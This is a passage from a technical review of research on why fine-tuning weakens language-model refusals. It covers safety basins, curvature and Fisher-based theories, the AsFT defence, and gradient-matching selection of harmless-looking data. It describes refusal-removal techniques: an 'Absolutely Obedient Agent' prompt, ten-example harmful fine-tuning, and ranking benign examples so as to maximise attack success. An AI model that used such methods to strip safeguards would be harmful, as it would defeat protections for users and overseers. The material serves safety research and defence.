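Peng and colleagues also recomputed VISAGE with different system prompts. One was Llama 2's default prompt, which contains explicit safety instructions, and another told the model to play an "Absolutely Obedient Agent".

| Model | No prompt | Default prompt | Llama 2's prompt | Obedient agent |
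|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 81.10 | – | 90.40 | 78.40 |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.68 | 85.32 | 85.32 | 86.56 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 73.56 | 77.37 | 81.62 | 81.61 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 64.90 | 82.04 | 73.69 | 75.54 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.3 | 56.13 | 82.03 | 80.18 | 77.13 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 20.78 | 74.11 | 85.66 | 52.65 |

Without a system prompt, Mistral v0.1 has the lowest VISAGE score by a wide margin. With Llama 2's system prompt, it ranks second of six, ahead of Llama 2. The weights are the same in both cases, so a VISAGE score describes a model together with a system prompt. That's reasonable for a company that always deploys its model with the same system prompt, but someone who downloads the weights can use any system prompt or none.

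The obedient-agent column is odd too. The prompt by itself slightly raises Llama 2's score, yet Qi and colleagues broke most of the model's refusals by training it on just ten "obedient agent" examples.

Computing a VISAGE score also takes much more computation than measuring the risk from harmful data directly. With 80 requests, 20 steps and three directions, one score requires about 4,800 answers from the model. The attack with ten harmful examples took five gradient steps on Llama 2, so a developer could run it on a spare copy of the model and then ask that copy all 520 AdvBench questions.

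### What random directions miss

Suppose a model has a million weights, with a curvature of 1,000 in ten directions and none in any other. A step of length 0.1 along one of the ten raises the loss by ½ × 1,000 × 0.1² = 5. A random step of the same length has on average only ten millionths of its squared length in those ten directions, so it raises the loss by 0.00005 on average. A random step would have to be about 316 times as long to raise the loss by 5. Random probing would therefore suggest a safe radius of about 32, even though a step of 0.1 along one of the ten directions raises the loss just as much.

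Trying more random directions hardly helps, because the chance that any given one has even 1% of its squared length in the ten sharp directions is below 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰.

Peng and colleagues ran into this problem when they plotted the path of a fine-tuning run. They explain that a random direction is nearly perpendicular to such a path and would show almost none of it, so they plotted it along the line from the original model to the fine-tuned one. The same objection applies to VISAGE, which uses random directions. Peng and colleagues' plot shows harmful fine-tuning "dragging" the model out of the basin, but it was almost certain to show this because any line from a model that refuses to one that complies must cross an edge somewhere.

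The most detailed measurements of basins come from Chen, Dong and colleagues' *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025, revised 2026), originally titled *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*. They found that pre-training creates a basin for basic abilities, and later training creates smaller basins inside it for maths, coding and safety. They measured the basins along random directions, worst-case directions and the directions that fine-tuning takes. Adversarial fine-tuning, which deliberately trains a model to lose an ability, moves the weights in nearly worst-case directions, where even a small change ruins the model.

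Chen and colleagues put the radius of one basin at about 251, the length of a random change with a standard deviation of 0.003 in each of 7 billion weights. The adversarial fine-tuning run moved the weights by 0.071, about 1/3,500 of that radius. If the loss were a quadratic bowl and this run reached the same loss as the random change, the curvature along its path would have to be about 12 million times the average. That is possible with 7 billion weights, for example if about 560 directions shared all the curvature.

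These figures are rough. Chen and colleagues give no attack success rate for the model that moved by 0.071, so the comparison doesn't prove that such a small change removed its refusals. They also use noise scales of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 in different sections, and one of their tables shows the coding score falling to zero by a noise scale of 0.006. The radius could easily be several times too large or too small, but that isn't enough to close a 3,500-fold gap.

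They also ran a statistical test to check that the directions they sampled were not flukes. If 300 random directions all show a basin, for example, such a test gives 95% confidence that at least 99% of all directions do. In the million-weight example, that conclusion would be true, but fine-tuning along one of the ten sharp directions would still wreck the model.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that a wide random basin limits the damage from any fine-tuning, adversarial or not, and they extend the argument to changes in the input. Guarantees of this kind usually limit how much the average score of many noisy copies of a model can change. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ per weight, moving all the copies by a distance d can change their average by at most 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.003, a move of 0.003 could change the average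 by up to 38 percentage points. For a move of 0.071, the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. Even with σ = 0.03, the limit for that move is 76 points. So the guarantee is real, but it is too weak to be useful at the distance the adversarial run covered, and it applies to the noisy average rather than to the model itself.

Chen and colleagues argue that a model fine-tuned on harmless data should keep its earlier abilities as long as it stays inside the random basin. This is plausible if harmless data push the weights in directions unrelated to safety. But Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama 2 on Alpaca, a harmless dataset, weakened its refusals. Either the weights left the basin or they moved in a direction far from random, and measuring the basin's radius beforehand would not have shown which.

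Basins also grew with model size across six versions of Qwen2.5, which agrees with Peng and colleagues' comparison of two Llama 2 models. Comparing basins across model sizes requires some care with units, because the same noise per weight has twice the total length in a model with four times as many weights. The little evidence on emergent misalignment doesn't fit the idea that wide basins protect models from fine-tuning, which would make the largest models the hardest to corrupt. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, the only two models that became misaligned in both runs had more than 200 billion weights.

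### Plateaus in refusals, slopes in the loss

Peng and colleagues thought that the basin was unique to safety. When they perturbed Llama 2's weights and tested it on maths, history and foreign policy questions, its scores changed gradually and were sometimes highest away from the original weights. Chen and colleagues, however, found basins for maths and coding too, and attributed their flatness to scoring each answer as a pass or a fail. The probability that the model gives to the right answer changes smoothly over the same region.

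The toy model of refusal, in which one weight w sets the log-odds of refusing, shows how both can be true. Peng and colleagues had their models always choose the most probable next token. Under that rule, the toy model refuses whenever w is above zero.

| w | Probability of refusal | Refusal loss | Curvature of the loss | ASR, most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0% |
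| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.197 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.644 | 0.249 | 0% |
| −0.1 | 48% | 0.744 | 0.249 | 100% |

The attack success rate (ASR), measured on the model's most probable answers, stays constant from w = 4 to w = 0.1, while the loss rises 35-fold. But users often get answers sampled from the model's probabilities, and at w = 1 the model would comply in 27% of those. A basin measured with the most probable answers can therefore make the model look safer than it would be in use.

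Measures built on second derivatives can't use a pass-or-fail score. Its second derivative is zero both on the floor of the basin and on the plateau outside it, so it contains no information about the edge. The Hessian has to be computed from the likelihood, where a wide basin doesn't imply low curvature. The curvature at the starting weights also doesn't locate the edge very well. The local quadratic approximation at w = 4 predicts a loss of 0.23 at the edge, where the true loss is 0.69.

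Because the likelihood changes smoothly, a developer who tracked the loss on refusals during fine-tuning would see it climb while ASR was still zero. Tracking this loss needs only forward passes, so a curvature measure would have to give an earlier or more reliable warning to justify the extra compute.

### Where the basin is narrow

Yang and colleagues looked for directions in which the basin is narrow. They define the alignment direction as the difference in weights between a chat model and the base model it was made from. They get a harmful direction by fine-tuning on harmful data. In this table, the tolerated change is the largest step that keeps the model safe. The last two columns show the share of unsafe answers after fine-tuning on the mixture of news and harmful examples.

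| Model | Tolerated, alignment direction | Tolerated, harmful direction | Unsafe, plain fine-tuning | Unsafe, AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 17.6% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 32.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 49.2% | 5.2% |

The basin is between 13 and 67 times as wide in the alignment direction as in the harmful one, which supports the argument about random probes. But even here, width is a poor predictor of safety after fine-tuning. Qwen has the widest basin in both directions and lost the most safety under plain fine-tuning. Three models are far too few for a firm conclusion, but these results give no evidence that models with wider basins stay safer after fine-tuning.

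Yang and colleagues use the measurements for protection instead. Their method, AsFT (Anchoring Safety in Fine-Tuning), splits the weight change into a part along the alignment direction and a part perpendicular to it, and adds a penalty on the second part to the training loss:

loss = task loss + λ ‖perpendicular part of ΔW‖².

Across four tasks with Llama 2, AsFT cut the average share of unsafe answers from 35.5% under plain fine-tuning to 6.9% and raised accuracy from 63.1% to 65.6%. Safe LoRA, an earlier method that projects the finished update onto a safe direction, gave 14.5% unsafe answers and 62.2% accuracy. For Llama 3, AsFT cut unsafe answers from 73.6% to 15.2%. Any λ between 0.1 and 10 gave a good compromise between safety and accuracy.

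It is less clear that AsFT works because of the alignment direction. Yang and colleagues found that harmful updates are nearly perpendicular to this direction, with an average cosine of 0.00063, and took this as a sign that perpendicular movement is dangerous. But in a space with billions of dimensions, almost every change is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, including the random changes that Peng and colleagues found to be safe. If we treat the alignment direction as a single direction in weight space, an update with a cosine of 0.00063 has less than a millionth of its squared length along it. AsFT then penalises nearly the whole update, which makes it close to a simple penalty on distance from the starting weights.

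One of their controls fits this reading. When they penalised movement along the alignment direction instead, the share of unsafe answers stayed high at every λ, as one would expect if the update hardly moved in that direction even without the penalty. Their baselines don't include the obvious comparison, a plain penalty on distance.

A variant of AsFT provides better evidence that direction matters. For models whose base weights are not public, Yang and colleagues estimate harmful directions from harmful data and steer the update away from them. Averaged over five dataset sizes, this reduced unsafe answers from 14.8% to 9.0%, compared with 3.2% for standard AsFT. The benefit is smaller, but it comes from restricting movement in directions already linked to harm. In principle, a developer could also use these directions to forecast how a planned fine-tune would affect safety, by computing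 its first few gradients and checking how much of the movement lies along the harmful directions.

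## Can curvature explain why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals?

If refusals depend on only a few directions in weight space, training on maths problems or dialogue summaries should barely affect them, because an update unrelated to refusals should behave like a random one and hardly move along those directions. Springer and colleagues prove that for a random update of length η in a model with n weights, the expected rise in the safety loss is η²/(2n) times the trace of the safety Fisher matrix, plus terms of order η³. With 3 billion weights and 100 sensitive directions of curvature 1,000 each, a random update of length 1 raises the loss by about 0.00002 on average. An update of the same length entirely within those directions would raise it by 500.

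Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened Llama 2's refusals, even though the dataset contains nothing harmful. Springer and colleagues cite work in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3% made little difference. So fine-tuning must move the weights along the directions that refusals are sensitive to far more than random updates would. The simplest explanation is that the updates overlap with those directions from the first step, because training on the new data changes some of the weights that refusals use. Springer and colleagues argue instead that the updates can start out orthogonal to those directions, and that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then turns the path towards them.

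### How the path bends

Their theory treats training as gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let t be the training time (the learning rate times the number of steps), g the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights θ*, and H the Hessian of that loss. The path is then

θ(t) − θ* = −t g + ½t² Hg + O(t³).

The first term is a straight step downhill. The next term appears because the gradient g changes as the weights move, and Hg is the rate of that change along g. Hg can have a component in a sensitive direction even if g has none.

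A toy model with two weights shows this. Let the fine-tuning loss be −x − 0.2xy and the safety loss 50y², and start from x = 0, y = 0. Only y matters for safety. The starting gradient is (−1, 0), so at first only x moves. But as x grows, the term −0.2xy makes the fine-tuning loss slope downhill along y as well. To leading order, x grows as t and y as 0.1t², so the safety loss is

50 × (0.1t²)² = 0.5t⁴.

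That is 0.5 at t = 1 and 8 at t = 2. The exact solution gives 0.503 and 8.22.

Springer and colleagues combine three requirements into the Alignment Instability Condition. In this table, F is the safety Fisher matrix at the start of fine-tuning, and P projects onto its top d eigenvectors, the sensitive directions.

| Condition | Requirement | In the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank sensitivity | The top d eigenvalues of F are at least λ, and the rest add up to at most ε | One eigenvalue is 100 and the other is 0 |
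| Initial orthogonality | The part of g in the sensitive directions has length at most ε | g = (−1, 0), so its part along y is 0 |
| Curvature coupling | ‖F^½ P Hg‖ ≥ γ | Hg = (0, 0.2), so γ = 10 × 0.2 = 2 |

They use these conditions to derive their main result, that safety loss grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴ early in training. Under that scaling, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. They say this is why refusals seem to collapse suddenly. Another possible reason is that an attack success rate measured on the most probable answers jumps even when the underlying loss climbs smoothly.

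Fourth-power growth also requires the starting gradient to be almost exactly orthogonal. If we add −0.01y to the toy fine-tuning loss, y grows as 0.01t + 0.1t². Until t = 0.1, most of the drift comes from the small initial overlap, and the safety loss grows roughly as t². An experimenter would see fourth-power growth only later in the run, if the approximation still held by then.

### Two problems with the proof

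The factor λ in the result is a small mistake, because the definition of γ already includes the safety curvature through F^½, and multiplying by λ counts it twice. If we double the toy safety loss to 100y², the damage doubles, but λ rises from 100 to 200 and γ² from 4 to 8, so λγ² quadruples. The proof in the appendix ends with γ²t⁴, without λ. In the toy model the leading term is γ²t⁴/8, which is the 0.5t⁴ found above.

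The other, more serious problem is that the proof starts from a lower bound on the safety loss that may be negative when t is small. The bound is half the squared length of the Fisher-weighted movement minus a remainder proportional to the cube of the total distance moved. The distance is proportional to t, so the remainder is of order t³. In the toy model, the first term is 0.5t⁴, which is smaller than t³ when t is small. If the remainder were as large as t³, the bound would be 0.5t⁴ − t³, which is negative until t = 2. The loss can't be negative, so a negative lower bound gives no information about it. A larger t doesn't help, because the expansions hold only near the start.

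This gap matters because the conclusion can be false. Keep the toy fine-tuning loss, but change the safety loss to

50(y − 0.1x²)².

At the starting point, this loss has the same Fisher matrix as 50y², and the training path is the same as before, so all three conditions hold with the same numbers. The starting model can also be optimal, as the theorem requires. For example, the model's output could be a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 10(y − 0.1x²) and variance 1, where the ideal mean is 0. But the valley in the safety loss now curves, and the path y ≈ 0.1x² runs along its floor, so the safety loss grows only as 0.00005t⁸, reaching 0.014 at t = 2. This counterexample is a deduction from the published definitions. It doesn't contradict the theorem about drift, because the path still bends into the direction that was sensitive at the start, but that bend doesn't have to do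 any damage.

The curved valley also complicates Springer and colleagues' argument that projecting updates away from the sensitive directions gives only temporary protection. In the toy model, this defence amounts to freezing y.

| Safety loss | Unprotected, t = 1 | Unprotected, t = 2 | y frozen, t = 1 | y frozen, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50y² | 0.50 | 8.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50(y − 0.1x²)² | 0.00005 | 0.014 | 0.5 | 8 |

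Freezing y protects the model completely throughout training in the straight valley, but in the curved valley it causes the damage that unprotected training avoids. Whether the defence works depends on how the sensitive direction turns as the weights move, which is not part of the three conditions.

An appendix by Springer and colleagues does let the sensitive directions turn, but requires the curvature coupling to be stronger than the turning. That requirement would exclude the curved valley, and a correct theorem may well need something like it. But the appendix's proof subtracts the same t³ remainder. In a June abstract, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), who include Springer, describe the framework more cautiously. They say that curvature "can induce" drift, that the conditions are sufficient for damage, and that the Fisher matrix is a "proxy" for its extent. They still present the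 fourth-power onset as proved.

The same caution applies to a related idea from Batra, Karuturi and colleagues. *The Geometry of Forgetting* defines the safe updates as an ellipsoid in weight space, containing every change δ for which ½δᵀFδ is small enough. With a limit of 0.5, this definition counts any x as safe for both toy safety losses, as long as y is between −0.1 and 0.1. That is exactly right for the straight valley, but in the curved valley the point x = 2, y = 0 is well inside these limits and has a safety loss of 8.

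Experiments are needed to show how much real valleys curve. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models keep the geometric structure of their loss landscapes for harmful content, which would support measuring a Fisher matrix once and reusing it. However, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) warns that fine-tuning may move the weights far enough for higher-order terms to dominate, and tests whether this happens in a 60-million-weight OLMo model fine-tuned on code.

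The theorem's assumption of an optimal starting model is hard to relax. Springer and colleagues offer a weaker version, which requires only that the safety loss rise at least as fast as the Fisher formula predicts, apart from a cubic error. But this still rules out any slope in the safety loss at the start, since a slope would let some small step lower the loss. Actual safety training stops before refusals are perfect, which can leave a slope. For example, the one-weight model of refusal refuses 98% of the time at w = 4. If it should always refuse, lowering w to 3 raises the refusal loss by 0.030, of which the slope contributes 0.018 and the curvature 0.009.

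### The overlap score

The experiments by Springer and colleagues test a different part of the theory. For each weight matrix, they computed gradients on 100 safe completions from BeaverTails, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers, and compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random matrix R of +1s and −1s. From these they formed a Fisher matrix F. They then fine-tuned the model, took the change ΔW in the same weight matrix and computed

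overlap score = (R vec(ΔW))ᵀ F (R vec(ΔW)),

where vec lists a matrix's entries in one long column. The score is the quadratic formula for safety loss, without the factor of ½ and in compressed form.

The reported eigenvalues of F fall off steeply, as low-rank sensitivity requires. Some of this drop is guaranteed, because F is estimated from 100 gradients and so can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096. F is also an empirical Fisher, because the completions come from a dataset, while the theory uses the true Fisher.

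Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets, both with LoRA and by updating all the weights. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the harmfulness of the models' answers to 520 AdvBench requests on a scale from 1 to 5. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 1.24 and Llama-3.2-3B averaged 1.11.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Llama, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
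|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K (school maths), 100 random examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Pure Bad (openly harmful) | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

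When all the weights changed, the two bad-advice datasets had overlap scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, and the benign datasets in the first three rows had much lower ones. Each model had one learning rate for every dataset, so the learning rate can't explain the separation. (Researchers also use the bad-advice datasets to produce emergent misalignment, but AdvBench measures only compliance with harmful requests.)

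The exception was Alpaca Top 100, a set of 100 Alpaca examples that an earlier team had picked because they damage refusals. Its overlap score was not clearly different from those of the benign datasets, although fine-tuning on it raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random compression added noise or that Alpaca is too diverse. A geometric check would have been most useful for this dataset because it looks harmless, whereas anyone who reads a file of bad medical advice can see that something is wrong with it.

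The overlap score may also have failed to flag GSM8K. The reported split between dataset categories implies that GSM8K's score was low for Qwen, yet harmfulness rose from 1.24 to 3.42.

Under LoRA, overlap was no longer linked to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues think either that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, so a Fisher matrix computed beforehand no longer fits, or that its constrained updates strengthen the curvature coupling. Nearly all the small add-ons people publish use LoRA, so this failure limits the score's use more than the missed dataset does. The LoRA runs also contradict their claim that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, since Llama scored 1.10 after training on either SamSum or GSM8K, slightly below its starting value.

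Springer and colleagues don't report how well the size of the weight change alone performs on the same models. That comparison would help because doubling ΔW quadruples the overlap score whatever its direction, so part of the separation could come from some datasets moving the weights further.

The paper describes the score as needing only the fine-tuning dataset and a precomputed Fisher matrix, but it also needs ΔW, so it assesses a finished run. It can't show whether the path bent, because two runs that finish at the same point get the same score, even if one headed straight for the sensitive directions and the other curved into them. Testing the fourth-power law would require measuring the loss on refusals at many points during training, but these experiments measured harmfulness only before and after.

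### Picking dangerous data by slope

The team behind Alpaca Top 100 did make a forecast from data, and they did it without curvature. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, started from what happens when a model takes one gradient step on a training example z. To first order, the step lowers the loss on any other example z′ by

η ⟨g(z), g(z′)⟩,

where η is the learning rate and the brackets denote the dot product of the two gradients. If z′ is a harmful request with a compliant answer, a large positive value means that training on z makes the harmful answer more likely.

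They took ten harmful requests about illegal activities and averaged the gradients for the harmful answers (g_harm) and for safe answers to the same requests (g_safe). They then ranked every example in a harmless dataset by

⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩.

He and colleagues call this gradient matching with bidirectional anchoring. The score is the first-order change in the log-odds of complying rather than refusing, except that the gradients are rescaled to equal length. They used only the first ten tokens of each answer, which gave more informative gradients, presumably because a refusal usually starts there.

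They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on the 100 highest-ranked examples, the 100 lowest-ranked and 100 random ones, using five random seeds for each set. Before fine-tuning, the model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% on the 520 AdvBench requests, as judged by GPT-3.5.

| Dataset and ranking | ASR, top 100 | ASR, random 100 | ASR, bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, harmful and safe answers | 66.5% | 13.0% | 3.8% |
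| Dolly, harmful and safe answers | 53.3% | 8.2% | 17.5% |
| GSM8K, harmful and safe answers | 53.4% | 41.0% | 19.4% |
| Alpaca, harmful answers only | 46.6% | 13.0% | 53.1% |
| Dolly, harmful answers only | 4.9% | 8.2% | 47.9% |

The 100 harmless-looking examples from Alpaca did as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, which gave 65.8%. On GSM8K, the bottom-ranked examples did far less harm than the top-ranked ones, but they also improved the model's maths less, raising its accuracy from 18.4% to 19.2%, compared with 21.0% for the top-ranked ones. So a developer could also use the ranking to choose safer training data, though the model might learn less from it.

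The last two rows show why the safe answers matter. When He and colleagues ranked examples only by similarity to harmful answers, the least similar were the most dangerous. They suspected confounding factors. One possibility is that training on some examples makes harmful answers slightly less likely but refusals much less likely. The model would then comply more often, but a ranking that ignores refusals would put those examples near the bottom.

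He et al. also measured the cosines between harmless and harmful gradients. The average was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and −0.04 for random Alpaca examples. These values are small, but much larger in magnitude than the 0.00001 or so that is typical of two random directions among 7 billion weights. In a direction with a curvature of 1,000, an update of length 1 raises the loss by 1.25 if its cosine with that direction is 0.05, and by 0.00000005 if the cosine is 0.00001. A small overlap could therefore explain why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals, even if the path does not bend.

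Even so, slopes at the start of training only partly predict which examples will weaken refusals. In the Dolly dataset, the bottom-ranked examples weakened refusals more than random ones did. He et al. found that smaller batches tended to raise the attack success rate, an effect that a ranking made before training can't reflect. Guo et al. found that top-ranked, bottom-ranked and random examples weakened refusals by similar amounts in their own models.

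The format of the examples is a simpler explanation for part of the result. Many of the top-ranked examples were lists or maths problems. When He and colleagues rewrote the answers in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, the ASR after fine-tuning rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. A model that has learned to begin with "1." is less likely to begin with "I'm sorry". A developer could check for list formatting without computing gradients, though gradient matching did find subsets that were more harmful than a random choice of lists (39.4%) or maths examples (56.3%).

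The examples chosen with Llama-2-7B's gradients also made other models less safe. They gave an attack success rate of 43.3% for Llama-3-8B, against 25.9% for random examples, and 48.8% against 34.2% for Gemma-7B. Those models have different weights and presumably different sensitive directions, so some of the danger must come from the data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations alongside the geometric ones, including safety training that affects only the first few tokens and similarity between the fine-tuning data and the safety data. These may be compatible with the geometric explanations. If refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens, that might be why so few directions in weight space are sensitive.

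### Slope and curvature, step by step

The local quadratic model can also split the forgetting at each training step into a part due to the slope of the old task's loss and a part due to its curvature. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* applies this to Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. The experiment first fine-tuned the model on a narrow dataset mixed with varying amounts of its original training data, then trained it on the original data alone and tracked how it lost the fine-tuned behaviour. The curvature term mattered more as the share of narrow data rose. Sharpness also rose steadily along the direction in which the later training moved the weights. Curvature could therefore erase the new behaviour even when the gradients of the two datasets did not conflict.

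The fine-tuned behaviour stands in for safety training, which is also fairly narrow and added late. But the experiment did not test refusals, and it used a model about a hundredth the size of Llama-2-7B.

In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) got different results with larger models. They trained Pythia-410M, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen3-0.6B to classify the sentiment of film reviews and then the topics of news articles. Among the steps sampled from the first two models, 19 raised the loss on the sentiment task by more than 0.05, and the slope term dominated in 17 of these. The other two were the same step of a run under two sets of answer labels, and curvature accounted for about half of one rise and 30% of the other. Over whole runs, the leftover after summing the slope terms added between 0.04 and 2.06 to the loss of probability on the old answers in all 13 reconstructed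 runs. That leftover includes both curvature and numerical error, so small curvature effects may add up.

These results don't settle whether Springer and colleagues are right, because curvature has a different role in their theory. The step-by-step studies measure the curvature of the old task's loss along a single step, whereas the theory is about how the curvature of the new task's loss bends the path. In the toy model with the straight valley, the step from t = 1 to t = 1.1 moves y from 0.1 to 0.121. The slope of the safety loss accounts for 0.21 of the damage and its curvature for 0.02, so a step-by-step analysis would attribute 90% of the damage to the slope. But that slope was zero at the start of the path and became nonzero only because the path bent.

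Ruscio and colleagues also found a cause of forgetting that the theory leaves out. Adam's steps combine the current gradient with a decaying average of earlier ones. In all 13 reconstructed runs, the current gradients on balance helped preserve the probability of the old answers, while the earlier gradients reduced it. In one Qwen run, the earlier gradients added 11.2 to the loss and the current ones subtracted 2.7. Most of the harm came from gradients at least five steps old. If refusals behave like these classification answers, a developer who checked only whether the fine-tuning gradient conflicts with refusals could wrongly predict whether fine-tuning will strengthen or weaken them.

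Testing the bending theory seems practical. Springer and colleagues propose estimating γ before training as a measure of risk, but they think the curvature calculation would take too much computation. The full Hessian certainly would, but γ needs only the vector Hg, which can be approximated from two gradients, and its dot products with about 100 safety gradients. Comparing the overlap of −tg with that of ½t²Hg, for the planned training time t, would show whether the slope or the bend should do more damage. The calculation would need adjusting for Adam, and rounding errors could make it unreliable in low-precision arithmetic. Because it uses only the starting model and the data, it would be a forecast, unlike the overlap score.

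## Does safety training make a model flatter, and is flatter safer?

If refusals are fragile because they depend on a few sharp directions, safety training that flattens those directions should make refusals harder to remove. Guo and colleagues measured this most directly. They gave a chat model extra safety training, then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples, and measured the curvature of its refusals at each stage. The safety training made the model far flatter by their measure, but the fine-tuning still got it to answer most harmful requests.

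### One model at three stages

Guo and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already refuse most harmful requests. They trained a lightly safety-trained version of each model on 256 further refusals and a heavily safety-trained version on about 10,000. GPT-4o wrote the refusals. They measured sharpness on 100 harmful requests from the larger safety-training set and 100 questions from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. Their measure was the top eigenvalue of the empirical Fisher, which they computed for one weight matrix at a time, with the refusals or the correct science answers as targets.

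The paper doesn't specify which of the two models these results come from, but they include layers 29 to 31. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and Qwen2.5-7B has 28, so the model must be Llama. The paper reports no such results for Qwen.

Before any extra safety training, the Llama model's curvature was more concentrated for refusals than for answers to science questions (SciQ). For refusals, the top direction in each matrix accounted for 49.1% of the curvature in the 64 largest directions, compared with 27.1% for SciQ. The top five directions accounted for 65.7% and 51.6%, respectively.

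Some of this concentration may come from the wording of the answers. Refusals resemble each other more than science answers do, and similar answers tend to give similar gradients. If 100 gradients have the same length and every pair has a cosine of 0.5, the top direction accounts for about half of their total squared length. Any stock reply might therefore give gradients as concentrated as those from refusals. One could check this by measuring the gradients for 100 varied questions, each paired with the same harmless sentence.

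Heavy safety training then lowered the top eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca partly reversed this, but only near the output, and the middle layers became even flatter. In the last layer's down-projection, the matrix that produces the feed-forward block's output, the top eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold. For comparison, Guo and colleagues trained a model on science questions and then on the same kind of harmless data. Its last-layer curvature for SciQ, a science question dataset, rose only 1.2-fold. They conclude that refusals depend on a narrow route from the model's internal recognition of harm to its output, and that harmless fine-tuning disrupts this route.

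### Much flatter, but not much safer

The table shows attack success rates (ASR) on HEx-PHI, Qi and colleagues' set of harmful instructions, after full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Before fine-tuning, the ordinary models scored 6.2% (Llama) and 7.3% (Qwen), and all the safety-trained versions scored 0%.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Ordinary | 256 extra refusals | 10,000 extra refusals |
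|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Alpaca | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama, Dolly | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen, Dolly | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |

Heavy safety training lowered the final ASR in three of the four rows, by 2 to 16 points, and raised it by 4 points in the fourth. Light safety training raised it in all four, by 4 to 10 points. The smaller gaps may be noise because each experiment used only two random seeds. The result was similar with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The ASR of the Llama model trained this way rose from 0% to 67.0% after further training on 100 Alpaca examples.

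If curvature determined the damage, the difference should be much larger. Under the quadratic formula, reducing curvature to a hundredth lets the weights move ten times as far for the same increase in loss. For Llama, the only model with a measured drop in curvature, the benefit was 16 points on one dataset and 2 on the other.

Curvature also ranks the three stages of Llama badly. StrongReject is another test of harmful requests.

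| Stage | Curvature of refusals | ASR, HEx-PHI | ASR, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Highest in most layers | 6.2% | 55.2% |
| After 10,000 refusals | About 100 times lower in most layers | 0% | 9.5% |
| After 100 Alpaca examples | Lower still in the middle, 11.2 times higher in the last layer | 59.6% | 53.0% |

After fine-tuning, the model was still flatter than the ordinary model in most of the middle layers. It was also about nine times flatter in the last layer, assuming that layer had first flattened a hundredfold, as most of the others had. Yet it was far less safe than the ordinary model on HEx-PHI and about equally unsafe on StrongReject. An auditor who took low curvature as a sign of safety would have preferred it to the ordinary model.

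### Flat because it is confident

A simple explanation is that low curvature mostly reflects how confidently the model gives the target answer. This is a deduction from the toy model of refusal, in which one weight sets the log-odds of refusing, not a finding by Guo and colleagues.

| Probability of refusal | Log-odds of refusal | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher, refusal as target |
|---|---|---|---|
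| 90% | 2.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

The log-odds are also the distance the weight must fall before the model is as likely to comply as to refuse. When the refusal probability rises from 90% to 99.9%, the true Fisher value falls about 90-fold and the empirical one 10,000-fold, but that distance only triples. Using the quadratic formula to estimate how far the weight could safely move would give an increase of about 9.5-fold from the true Fisher value and 100-fold from the empirical one. A hundredfold fall in the empirical value, like the one in Llama, requires the refusal probability to rise only from 90% to 99%, which roughly doubles the distance.

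The empirical Fisher can fall even when the model refuses just as often as before. Suppose a model always refuses, but begins half of its refusals with "I'm sorry" and half with "I can't". If the target begins with "I'm sorry", the value for that choice is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. If training then teaches the model to say "I'm sorry" 95% of the time, the value drops a hundredfold, to 0.0025. Llama's extra safety training consisted of five passes over GPT-4o's refusals, and the curvature measurement used 100 requests from that same training set, so the model had already been trained on both the wording and the particular requests.

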